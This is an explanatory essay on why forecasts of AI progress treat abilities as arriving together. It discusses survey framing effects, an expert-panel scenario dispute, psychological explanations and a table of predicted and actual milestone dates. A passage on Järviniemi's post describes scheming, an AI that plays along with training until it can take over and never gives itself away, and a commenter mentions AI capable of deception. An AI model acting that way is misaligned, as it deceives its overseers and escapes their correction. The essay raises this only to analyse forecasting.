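The even-odds dates are far apart and in the wrong order. HLMI covers every task, including those that make up every job. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) points out that HLMI should therefore come no earlier than full automation.

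Respondents even expected some single jobs to be automated later than HLMI would arrive. A machine that can do every task can do AI research, but in 2016 the median forecast for a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 50 years for automating the job of AI researcher. The difference is larger in the averaged curves, which the revised version of the 2016 paper breaks down by where respondents had studied. Those who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and the automation of AI researchers 109 years away. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years.

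The pattern had not gone away by 2023, when the forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers again fell after HLMI. So did the forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the 2023 results, put that 27 years away, when HLMI was 24 years away. (Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium problems, three years after the survey, though the question was about AI solving such a problem without further human input.)

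AI Impacts randomly assigned some people to answer about all tasks and others to answer about all jobs, so the gap doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. Two random groups of this size should hold similar views on average, so the gap must come from the questions and not from differences between the people who answered them.

The jobs group also showed signs of confusion. In 2016 its members named an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. Their median estimate for an even chance of this happening was 100 years, but it was 90 years for all occupations, even though that includes the one they named. A few skipped or misread questions could produce a difference of this size, but it suggests that the exact dates are not very reliable.

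### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the gap exists, but their preprint lists several possible explanations. The survey's other answers make some of these more plausible than others.

One possible explanation is that people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, they should have given the latest dates to jobs that require manual work. But in 2016 respondents expected machines to match surgeons by 2053, before HLMI, and AI researchers, who mostly work at desks, decades after it. In 2023, respondents' suggestions for the last job to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics (91 suggestions), followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Apart from some of the healthcare jobs, manual work isn't what makes these jobs hard.

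Another possibility is that people estimated when employers would replace workers, although both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". This mistake would probably have delayed the dates for every job, since firms take time to reorganise. Yet in 2016 the median answers gave an even chance of automation within 10 years for truck drivers and 13.5 for retail salespeople. Adoption might still have influenced the answers about surgeons, if respondents imagined patients refusing to let a machine operate on them, but it is hard to see how adoption could add seventy years to the total.

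The instructions also differed. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the jobs group could allow for wars and other disasters that might hold AI back.

In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published 2023 curves, the jobs group gave full automation a 20 percent chance by 2051, while the tasks group gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047. If the groups disagreed only about such disasters, the jobs group must have thought there was at least a 60 percent chance (1 − 0.2/0.5) of one stopping the automation of work by 2051. That is much too high to be believable as the main explanation, though a smaller chance could account for part of the gap.

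The remaining possible explanation is that thinking about particular jobs affected the answers. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, the jobs group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated. They then named a job likely to be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for it. They had therefore just thought of a job that would be slow to automate when they estimated when machines could do every job. The people who estimated HLMI had no such prompt.

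The answers to a third set of questions fit this explanation. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues used these answers to calculate how long each area would take to reach that level at the same pace. The median in 2023 was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation.

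However, HLMI depends on the slowest area of AI, and the median area is only a typical one. If the typical area needs 19 years, we should expect the slowest to take much longer than 24. So it looks as if people who were asked about every task gave roughly the date when they expected AI to do a typical task, while people who had to think of the hardest job gave a date for that job. The comparison is rough because some of the "areas" are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and a few successful methods might be enough to do everything. Most respondents also thought progress had sped up during their careers, so 19 years is probably too long.

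The order of the questions doesn't explain everything, because people gave their date for AI researchers before they had to name a final job, and it was already later than the other group's date for HLMI. Perhaps people notice difficulties when they consider any concrete job that they overlook when they consider "every task". Or perhaps AI researchers think AI research is especially hard, which would fit their choice of computing and mathematics as the field most likely to contain the last human job.

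AI Impacts could separate these effects by asking one group about full automation without mentioning any jobs first and another about HLMI after the list of jobs. None of the three surveys did this.

The data also don't rule out a real gap. Grace and colleagues concede that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. A ward doctor reads scans, prescribes drugs and talks to relatives, but also decides which of these to do next and notices when a case isn't routine. Someone who doesn't count this deciding and noticing as "tasks" could consistently believe that machines will do every task by 2047 and every job only by 2116. On that reading, the surveys forecast an intermediate period of about seventy years in which machines can do each of a doctor's tasks but not the whole job. This reading fits poorly with the definition of HLMI, because deciding what to do next is surely something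 that human workers do. But respondents had a few seconds to interpret the word "task", and we don't know how they interpreted it.

### Years or probabilities

The surveys contain a second framing effect, unrelated to jobs. AI Impacts gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for years ("in how many years will there be an even chance of HLMI?"). It gave the other half years and asked for probabilities ("how likely is HLMI within 20 years?"). Someone with a settled view should give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

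Experts give later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when they are given years and asked for probabilities than when they are given probabilities and asked for years. In 2023, the even-odds date was 34 years away in the first group and 17 years away in the second. The 2016 survey found the same pattern. The median respondent said 40 years when asked for the date with an even chance, but 30 percent when asked for the chance within 40 years. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts, so the researchers weight them equally.

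This effect can't explain the gap between tasks and jobs, because the gap appears in both versions of the question. In 2023, when people were given a 50 percent chance and asked for the number of years, the medians of their raw answers were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. When people were given 20 years and asked for the chance, the medians were 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for full automation. In 2016, the corresponding chances were 10 percent and 0.01 percent.

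The two effects add up. Depending on the wording, the median AI researcher in 2023 gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing all human work within 20 years, or a 10 percent chance within 50 years.

The date for full automation is also fragile because opinion about it is split. Adamczewski found that for years such as 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave a probability near zero, many gave one near 100 percent, and fewer gave one in between. The average therefore reflects hardly anyone's view, and it rises very slowly. In the published analysis, the averaged curve for full automation passes 20 percent in 2051 and doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843.

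The curve is so flat that a small change in opinion moves the date a long way. It climbs about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and the even-odds date, so raising the average probability by five points would bring that date forward by ten years or more. This may partly explain why the forecast for full automation moved 48 years closer between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer. Forecasts for 32 single tasks moved an average of one year closer over the same period, though most of those tasks were only about a decade away to begin with.

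Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and merges the answers. The merged forecast, which uses the median opinion instead of the mean, gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Merging is reasonable if the gap between the answers is a framing effect. If the gap reflects a real difference between doing tasks and holding a job, then 2073 is a compromise between two dates that people meant to be different. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement.

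The argument for merging is partly about how people use the results. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either endpoint. Six gave only the date for HLMI, and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but most of these articles left out the later forecast, for full automation, which came from the people who had been made to think about particular jobs.

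### Three ready-made futures

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a great deal of uncertainty would remain even if the experts all came to agree.

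Most of the panel's questions are about one measurable thing. But the first survey also described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, slow, moderate and rapid progress, each covering many abilities. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours and can make a three-minute song as good as a record label's, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, but more slowly than most people and with occasional help.

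None of the scenarios has AI far ahead in research and far behind in housework. The institute acknowledged in its instructions that panellists might expect slow progress in some abilities and fast progress in others, and told them to choose the scenario that fitted best "in sum". As a result, a panellist who expects superb mathematicians and clumsy robots may give the same answer as one who expects moderate progress in everything. The Riemann proof shows the difficulty of judging these abilities together, since it counts against the slow scenario, in which AI rarely solves difficult problems, but is no evidence about whether a robot can load a dishwasher.

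Yarrow Bouchard (2025) raised a different objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard argued that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so someone who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable option, and the choices might have nudged everyone else towards predicting faster progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panellists who expected even slower progress could still choose the slow scenario as the "best matching" one, and that some panellists thought it had already happened. Bouchard was right that asking the question in only one way makes it impossible to measure how much the options influenced people. Murphy said the institute was including tests of framing in later surveys.

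The dispute that led to a correction was about how the institute reported the answers. It had announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one a 28 percent chance. Bouchard first pointed out that these could only be the chances that each scenario would be the best match of the three, since reality might not closely resemble any of them. Murphy agreed and promised to add the qualification.

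Bouchard then noticed a more serious problem. The panellists had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so an answer of 23 percent is a predicted share of a vote rather than a probability that the scenario will happen. Bouchard compared it to an election forecast, where a candidate expected to get 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning.

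An invented example shows how much this matters for uneven AI. Suppose one panellist sees a 20 percent chance of spectacular progress in everything. This panellist expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if that happens and only 5 percent if it doesn't, so the expected share is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5, or 22 percent. A second panellist is certain that AI will be brilliant at some things and poor at others, and that this will impress 22 percent of the panel enough to choose "rapid". Both would answer 22 percent, although the first sees a one-in-five chance of the rapid scenario and the second sees almost none.

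Murphy defended the design by saying that it lets the institute reward accurate answers. No measurement in 2030 will settle whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count votes. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answer a probability. After further criticism from Bouchard and another forum user, titotal, the institute changed its report. By 2 December 2025 the report stated that the average expert thinks 23 percent of the panellists will say AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

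The correction fixed the description of the number, but it could not show what the panellists expected of each ability. Murphy explained that a fuller set of scenarios would have been unmanageable, and three speeds in each of six areas, such as research, programming, writing, music, driving and household robots, would indeed give 729 combinations. The institute could instead have asked six questions, one about the speed in each area. The answers would have shown which abilities the experts expected to lead and which to lag, though not how likely they thought it was that all six would move together.

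## Why do people imagine the abilities arriving together?

A survey designer may put novels, research and housework into one scenario to save space, but people often group such abilities without prompting. One likely reason is that they learned to judge ability by judging other people, whose abilities do go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests. If a stranger on a train explains quantum mechanics to us, we assume they can also read the timetable, and we are nearly always right.

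### Judging a machine as if it were a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, turn this habit into a small mathematical model. Everyone who attempts a task has one number for ability, and every task has one number for difficulty. Succeeding at a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, and failing at an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. Examiners use models of this kind to score standardised tests, and they work well for pupils.

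The trouble starts when people apply the model to AI, because they don't know which tasks are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that they fill the gap with what they know about people:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

λ ranges from 0, where people see correctly what is hard for AI, to 1, where they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. Someone with a high λ pictures something much like Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein, on which the machine sits at one point and can do whatever a person at that point could do.

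To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics exam. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, and gave the same questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82 percent right, and it missed about a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard.

A group of 911 online participants, who were paid more for accurate answers, predicted how ChatGPT would do on maths questions. They gave it about a 90 percent chance on the easiest questions and 65 percent on the hardest. Another 222 participants made predictions about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell from about 85 percent to 30. The drop for ChatGPT was only about half as large, which might mean that people only partly expect machines to struggle with what humans find hard, or that they think of ChatGPT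 as a person who is good at maths. Among the participants who were most optimistic about the random person, estimates fell at almost exactly the same rate as those for ChatGPT.

In a later experiment, participants chose between a person and an AI to answer two kinds of question. People got 78 percent of the "blue" questions right and 23 percent of the "green" ones, while the AI got 66 percent of each. The best policy is to choose people for the blue questions and the AI for the green ones. But someone who believes in a single scale of ability can't settle on that policy, because once they see how much better the AI does on green questions, they conclude that it is more able and should do better on the blue ones too.

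Each of the 117 participants made 60 choices, saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded, and then made a final decision about both kinds of question. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 percent of participants gave it both kinds, compared with 15 percent when it was an anonymous "black box". With the humanlike AI, 55 percent found the best policy, compared with 73 percent with the black box. So even with the humanlike AI, most people learned that it was better at one kind of question and worse at the other. But they had 60 rounds of feedback to learn from, and someone forecasting the AI of 2040 has none.

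The habit can also make people too pessimistic. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. When the mistakes were ones a person might make, 49 percent of the parents still chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39 percent when the answers were equally useless but stranger. If forecasters reason like this, they will expect every ability sooner after an impressive success and later after a silly failure, including abilities that have little to do with either.

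In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people generalise from one of a language model's answers. They asked online participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles.

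For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers had to train a separate program to find the pairs where they did. The program predicts that when a model gets a chemistry question wrong, people are likely to revise their view of how it will do on a question about metabolism. When it gets a question about a television sitcom right, the program predicts that they are unlikely to revise their view of its arithmetic.

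This counts against the idea that people treat intelligence as a single package. Someone who generalises in this way might conclude from the Riemann proof that AI is good at physics, but not that it can fold towels. They would expect several bundles of related abilities, which is closer to the truth. But one answer about a sitcom is very weak evidence, and participants may have started with a general impression of how clever language models are. The experiment measured how people revise that impression but didn't examine where it came from.

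People also misjudge how models will do on closely related tasks. In one study, participants who saw an unnamed language model keep track of which footballer was playing in which position became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly. When the researchers gave both questions to a real model, Llama-2, it got the first right and the second wrong. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants predicted other people's answers quite well and language models' answers much worse. Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, thinks people may get better at predicting the models by using them more.

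Something similar happens when people predict what an AI will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) compares people's guesses about the decisions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with the decisions that GPT-4o and human participants actually made. On average, the guesses were much closer to the human participants' choices than to GPT-4o's. Because the study concerns preferences rather than abilities, it supports the general tendency to expect AI to resemble people, but not the claim that people expect its abilities to arrive together.

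All these participants were ordinary users or paid volunteers, and professional forecasters know far more about AI. *Position* (2024), a paper criticising loose claims about AGI, argues that the pressure to see machines in human terms also affects experts. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) described four fallacies in AI researchers' common assumptions. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises one of them as the belief that progress in any narrow domain is ultimately progress towards general AI. Another is the uncritical use of human words for what programs do. If we say that a program "reads" a text, we may expect it to do the other things that readers do.

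Mitchell's evidence is the field's history of overconfident predictions, which could have other causes, such as the need to attract funding. Hanson's recollection of the 1960s is a better example, because specialists then assumed that anything able to play chess must be smart, inferring general intelligence from one ability. Such an inference is sometimes reasonable. AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so forecasters can reasonably expect some abilities to arrive together.

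### An olympiad and "Real Intelligence"

There is one detailed account of an AI forecaster making this mistake. Olli Järviniemi, who works on AI safety, thought a prediction market was too high in giving AI a 25 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. After a system built by Google DeepMind came within a point of gold, Järviniemi sat down in 2024 with pen and paper to work out why the forecast had failed.

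In *Near-mode thinking on AI*, Järviniemi identifies two errors in an earlier forecast about AI and the mathematical olympiad. The first was doubting that the big AI companies would seriously try, even though OpenAI had already worked on formal theorem proving and DeepMind on olympiad geometry. The second, more important error was assuming that doing well at the olympiad would take "Real Intelligence", meaning a general model stronger than any that then existed. DeepMind's system was narrower than that. Järviniemi would have denied that olympiad problems were AI-complete, but had made the forecast as if they nearly were.

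It would have been better to imagine DeepMind attempting the olympiad and ask which methods its researchers would use and how well those would work. Järviniemi doesn't think this would have produced the right date, only less surprise. The lesson was that the first AI to manage one task will often not be the first to manage another. Järviniemi qualifies this in a footnote, noting that language models had solved many notoriously hard problems at once. The AI systems that reached the gold-medal standard a year later were general-purpose language models, so the olympiad supports the lesson less clearly than it seemed to in 2024.

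The post applies the same method to *scheming*, in which an AI plays along with its training until it is in a position to take over. Järviniemi had regarded this as more or less the default outcome, but had not thought through what it requires. The model has to understand that its inputs are prompts written by people, that it is in training, and what the training rewards. It has to keep thinking about this whatever the prompt is about, and never give itself away. People who picture a superintelligence have no reason to list these abilities, because it would easily have them all. The list is needed when designing tests for next year's model, which may have some of the abilities and lack others.

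Järviniemi came to see superhuman performance in general as more ordinary. A robot that juggles better than any person would keep a couple more balls in the air and throw them a bit higher and more accurately. It wouldn't need an extra quality that also made it good at everything else.

One person's memory of a failed forecast is weak evidence. Järviniemi chose the case because it had failed, and a forecaster who made the same assumption about another task and was right would have had less reason to write about it. Still, it is direct testimony from an AI forecaster, which we can't get from any of the experiments.

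### Do distant events blur together?

Hanson calls concrete thinking "near mode" and abstract thinking "far mode". The names come from his reading of *construal level theory*, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. Their paper *Temporal Construal* proposes that the further away an event is in time, the more we think of it in terms of a few abstract features that seem to capture its essence. *Near-Far Summary*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, adds that thinking about anything far away brings other far-away things to mind. Another post on the blog says that in far mode we assume "fewer relevant categories that are each more uniform internally". A category such as "the AI of 2050" would then seem to have one level of ability throughout.

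Liberman, Sagristano and Trope (2002) tested something close to this in *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal*. They asked 84 students to imagine events such as a camping trip or a yard sale, and to sort 38 related objects into groups. Students who imagined the events happening in the coming days used an average of 7.06 groups, compared with 5.90 for those who imagined them months or a year ahead. For example, hot dogs and marshmallows were more likely to be in the same group when the camping trip was a long way off.

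In *Predicting the Near and Distant Future*, Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope (2006) asked people how well they would do on a test. When the test was in the distant future, people ignored whether the questions would be multiple choice or open-ended and relied on how much they thought they knew about the subject. Forecasters do much the same when they predict AI's future performance from its general intelligence and ignore what each task demands.

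Construal level theory has recently come into serious doubt, though these results would make it a good explanation if it were secure. In the original experiment on time, which Liberman and Trope published in 1998, 32 people chose between two descriptions of actions such as locking a door, which could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined doing these things next year chose more of the abstract descriptions than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, which is large.

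Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment with 2,941 people as part of a project involving 78 laboratories, and found a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the original effect implies that the person thinking about next year would give the more abstract answers about 74 percent of the time. The new effect implies about 52 percent, when chance alone would give 50. The effects of distance in space and of low probability were even smaller.

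Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argued that many participants were inattentive or weren't native speakers of the study's language, and that some translations had changed the meaning of the materials. They also found an effect of time when they reanalysed some of the data and when they ran a new study. Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023) give the theory some independent support in *Association between abstraction level and time*. They found that people associate words about the future with abstract words, but found little sign of this for words about the past.

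The large replication tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly. It did not repeat the experiment on predicting test results, which is the one most like AI forecasting, so that finding may still be sound even though its proposed cause now looks doubtful. For now, it is unwise to explain a habit of AI forecasters by an effect that almost disappeared in a study of thousands of people.

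The theory also gives little indication of whether forecasts will be too early or too late. It suggests that people will bunch together their dates for distant abilities and be overconfident about them. *Distance* can't explain why AI researchers expected HLMI decades before full automation, because both are roughly equally remote. Perhaps naming a surgeon or a truck driver makes people think more concretely, but then the concrete example would explain the gap, whatever its distance in time.

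### Wholes, parts and lists of obstacles

Psychologists have better-established explanations for why people judge a whole differently from its parts, but these explanations don't all predict that forecast dates will shift in the same direction.

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. In one experiment, at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul, they asked 115 people, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second event includes the first, so it can't be more likely. But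 the average estimate was 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone, because the invasion gave people a reason for the suspension.

If this holds for AI, a detailed story in which machines take over research, then factories, then everything else will seem more likely than a bare prediction that they will do everything, so people who read the story should give earlier dates. The surveys can't confirm this, because the HLMI question contains no story. The Forecasting Research Institute's three scenarios are detailed, but the panellists had to choose the best match, so their answers don't show whether the details made any scenario seem more likely in itself.

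People also make a simpler mistake, which the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel demonstrated in 1973. They overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. Suppose you can bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 percent are red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, though that bet has a 48 percent chance of winning and the single draw has a 50 percent chance. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the 90 percent figure and don't reduce it enough.

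HLMI requires AI to be able to do every task, which is like drawing a very long run of red marbles. If people start from the date for a typical task and don't move it far enough into the future, they will predict HLMI too early. The survey dates for HLMI seem to fit this pattern, since they were close to those for a typical area of AI. But AI tasks, unlike the marbles, are not independent, so a small adjustment isn't proof of a mistake.

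The last of these effects is *unpacking*. Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself, so a description that mentions more possibilities makes the event seem more likely. When they asked students what share of deaths in the United States were due to natural causes, the average answer was 58 percent. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, which added up to 73 percent.

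"Every job is automatable by 2070" is false if surgeons, AI researchers or any other workers are still needed. Someone who has just thought about these jobs has specific ways the statement could fail in mind, so failure should seem more likely to them and their date should be later. The survey gap is in this direction, since the people asked about full automation gave later dates and only they had just considered particular jobs.

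Unpacking could plausibly explain the size of the gap as well. The median answers in 2023 imply a 70 percent chance that HLMI would not arrive within 20 years and a 98 percent chance that full automation would not, which is 1.4 times as high. In the study of deaths, unpacking made the estimate about 1.3 times as high. This is only a rough comparison, partly because no probability can go above 100 percent. But it suggests that a gap of 69 years doesn't require an unusually large psychological effect when the curve is as flat as the one for full automation.

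Unpacking can also make forecast dates earlier. The theory predicts that full automation would have seemed more likely if AI Impacts had asked people to consider separately whether larger models, better algorithms or AI-run research might achieve it. The theory therefore explains why the answers depend on what people have just been thinking about, but we can't use it to decide which answer to trust.

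### One date by definition

Some causes are unrelated to how people picture AI. For example, a forecaster may have a detailed, uneven path in mind and still publish a single year because that is what they were asked for.

The term AGI encourages people to imagine the abilities arriving together. Toner argued in 2026 that it is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas that people mistake for one point. Definitions differ on whether AI must match people or exceed them, and on whether it must do so at all tasks, most tasks, or only economically valuable work. If AI had improved smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, it would have met all these definitions at about the same time. While AGI was far off, the differences hardly mattered, and the term was useful for distinguishing the systems people hoped to build from the spam filters they had. By early 2026, some serious people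 thought AGI had arrived, and others thought it was at least a decade away.

Toner's account competes with construal level theory. Both explain why people would treat a distant AGI as one thing and notice its parts as it gets closer. But Toner's doesn't rely on any psychological quirk, because the single term was good enough for most purposes when AGI was far off.

The way people talk about AGI adds to the impression of a single moment. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* compares the search for AGI with the Manhattan Project. It was obvious that the bomb worked, and it changed the world at once. Many people expect AGI to be just as obvious and to have effects just as quickly. Companies have reasons to encourage this expectation. Their leaders have promised AGI within a few years, and part of what investors pay for the companies may rest on those promises. A single date for AGI is also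 a more appealing promise than separate dates for many abilities.

Forecasting sites and prediction markets also need a rule for deciding when an event has happened. As AI Snake Oil points out, Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, which makes the question possible to settle. But a machine could pass those exams and still be very bad at folding towels, so the title covers much more than the rule tests. Someone who reads only the title will take the forecast as a date for human-level ability at everything.

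Forecasting methods can also impose a single date. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that comparing computers with the brain mainly gives information about when AI will have humanlike abilities. Bostrom made this kind of comparison in 1998. The same post says that HLMI will come after the events that matter most, and quotes the researcher Michael Aird's suggestion that it may be more useful to know when earlier levels of ability will arrive, in what order and how far apart. At least some people in the forecasting community therefore understood the alternative, so a failure of imagination can't explain all of their single dates.

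People also focus on the stage where the stakes are highest. Järviniemi suspects that thinking about full superintelligence, which would be better than humanity at practically everything, had made it harder to see how ordinary the first superhuman abilities might be. A commenter replied that Järviniemi was now thinking "Too near!" and that the stage to worry about is when an AI understands its own situation and is capable of classical deception, because the much larger risks will come then.

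This can be a sensible way to set priorities, because someone who thinks that only the last stage could cause human extinction has good reason to spend most of their time on it. It becomes a mistake if they assume that the stage they have studied most will arrive next, or that the dangerous abilities will all appear together. Toner suggests that people who expect AI to transform the world suddenly should name the event they think will trigger the change. It might be the full automation of AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and those could be many years apart.

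### Which explanations have the best support?

Definitions and question formats are the best-supported explanation, because they affect forecasters directly and anyone can read the wording. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a single date by definition, however the respondent expects abilities to develop. This explains why so many published forecasts are about the endpoint, but it doesn't show whether the forecasters expect abilities to arrive together.

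The best-supported cause of the belief that AI abilities will arrive together is people's habit of judging machines by what they know about other people. When Dreyfuss and Raux randomly varied how human an AI seemed, the number of people who treated it as better at everything changed. Vafa and colleagues found that people mostly generalise between related subjects, which limits the claim.

Unpacking comes next, because it is a well-established effect and predicts the direction of the survey gap. But it was not the only difference between the two groups of researchers, and the gap could also reflect a real distinction between tasks and jobs. The conjunction fallacy has some support because Tversky and Kahneman found it among professional analysts, though those analysts were forecasting diplomacy rather than AI. The pull of high stakes has little support beyond Järviniemi's own account. Construal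 level theory comes last because its central effect nearly vanished in the largest attempt to replicate it.

Nobody has tested any of these psychological explanations on people who forecast AI, though it would not be hard. Researchers could ask forecasters for the chance that AI will be able to do each of ten tasks by 2035, and then for the chance that it will be able to do all ten. Comparing the answers would show how closely each forecaster thinks the abilities are linked. If describing the AI as a humanlike assistant instead of a black box changed the estimate for all ten together but not the separate estimates, that would be direct evidence that forecasters bundle abilities because they are thinking of a person.

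## How well did forecasters predict which abilities would come first?

The AI Impacts surveys asked AI researchers to predict when AI would master dozens of individual tasks, as well as when it would reach the endpoint of its development. As of December 2026, enough of those predictions can be checked to compare the predicted order with the actual one. In the first few years, the researchers were about right on how many tasks AI would master, but only slightly better than chance on which ones. Their predictions about mathematics later proved wrong by decades.

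### Predicted and actual dates

The table shows when respondents as a group expected each task to have an even chance of being feasible. Feasible means that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The first seven rows come from the 2016 survey, whose full wording appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The last two come from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

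| Task | What the wording requires | Even-odds date (years after the survey) | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | As well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 2022 (5.6) | Good folds, but too slow |
| Telephone banking | As well as human operators, without annoying customers more | 2024 (8.2) | No clear success |
| High-school history essay | Earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 (9.6) | Reached about 2023 |
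| 5 km race through city streets | A two-legged robot beats the fastest human runners | 2028 (11.8) | Fast enough since April 2026 |
| Bestselling novel or story | Good enough for the *New York Times* list | 2049 (33) | Hard to judge |
| Putnam mathematics competition | As well as the best human entrants | 2050 (33.8) | Reached in late 2025 |
| Mathematical research | Routinely and autonomously proves theorems fit for top journals, and comes up with them too | 2059 (43.4); the 2023 survey moved it to 2045 (22) | Probably reached in October 2026 |
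| Wire a new house | From a one-sentence description, with no more human input | 2040 (17) | Not reached |
| Long-unsolved mathematics problem | Solves one from a list, with no more human input | 2050 (27) | Reached in autumn 2026 |

Several of these verdicts depend on the exact wording. The laundry verdict depends on "as fast as". humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry "solved"* (2026) reports that Memo, a wheeled home robot made by Sunday Robotics, folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts in homes it had never seen. People rated the folds 4.72 out of 5 on average, so Memo may already fold as well as a shop employee. But its median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, while a practised person folds a T-shirt in well under a minute.

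The French towel robot comes closer to a worker's pace, but it folded only towels. Another home robot, Neo, attempts laundry, but DeGeurin notes that a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely, so this doesn't count as a machine doing the job. The milestone is almost five years overdue, but it may be close, since under the survey's definition a leading lab only has to be able to get there within a year.

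Running, by contrast, came sooner than forecasters expected. Respondents thought a robot would win a street race about six years after one could fold laundry. In April 2026 a humanoid robot called Flash, steering itself, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds. At Flash's average pace, five kilometres takes just under 12 minutes, which is faster than anyone has run the distance. A year earlier only six teams had finished the race, all in more than two and a half hours. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58.

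Respondents expected robots to fold shirts before they could run fast, but robots became fast runners about two years early and are still slow at folding shirts. It is therefore too simple to say that robotics was slower than expected. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) calls laundry "the real test".

The essay milestone requires AI to write an essay that gets high grades and passes a plagiarism detector. AI met the first condition roughly three years early, in March 2023, when GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. In 2016 plagiarism detectors looked for copied passages, and language models seldom copy whole passages, so their essays would probably pass. Schools now also use programs that try to recognise AI writing. If those count as plagiarism detectors, whether AI has met the second condition depends on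 which program a school uses.

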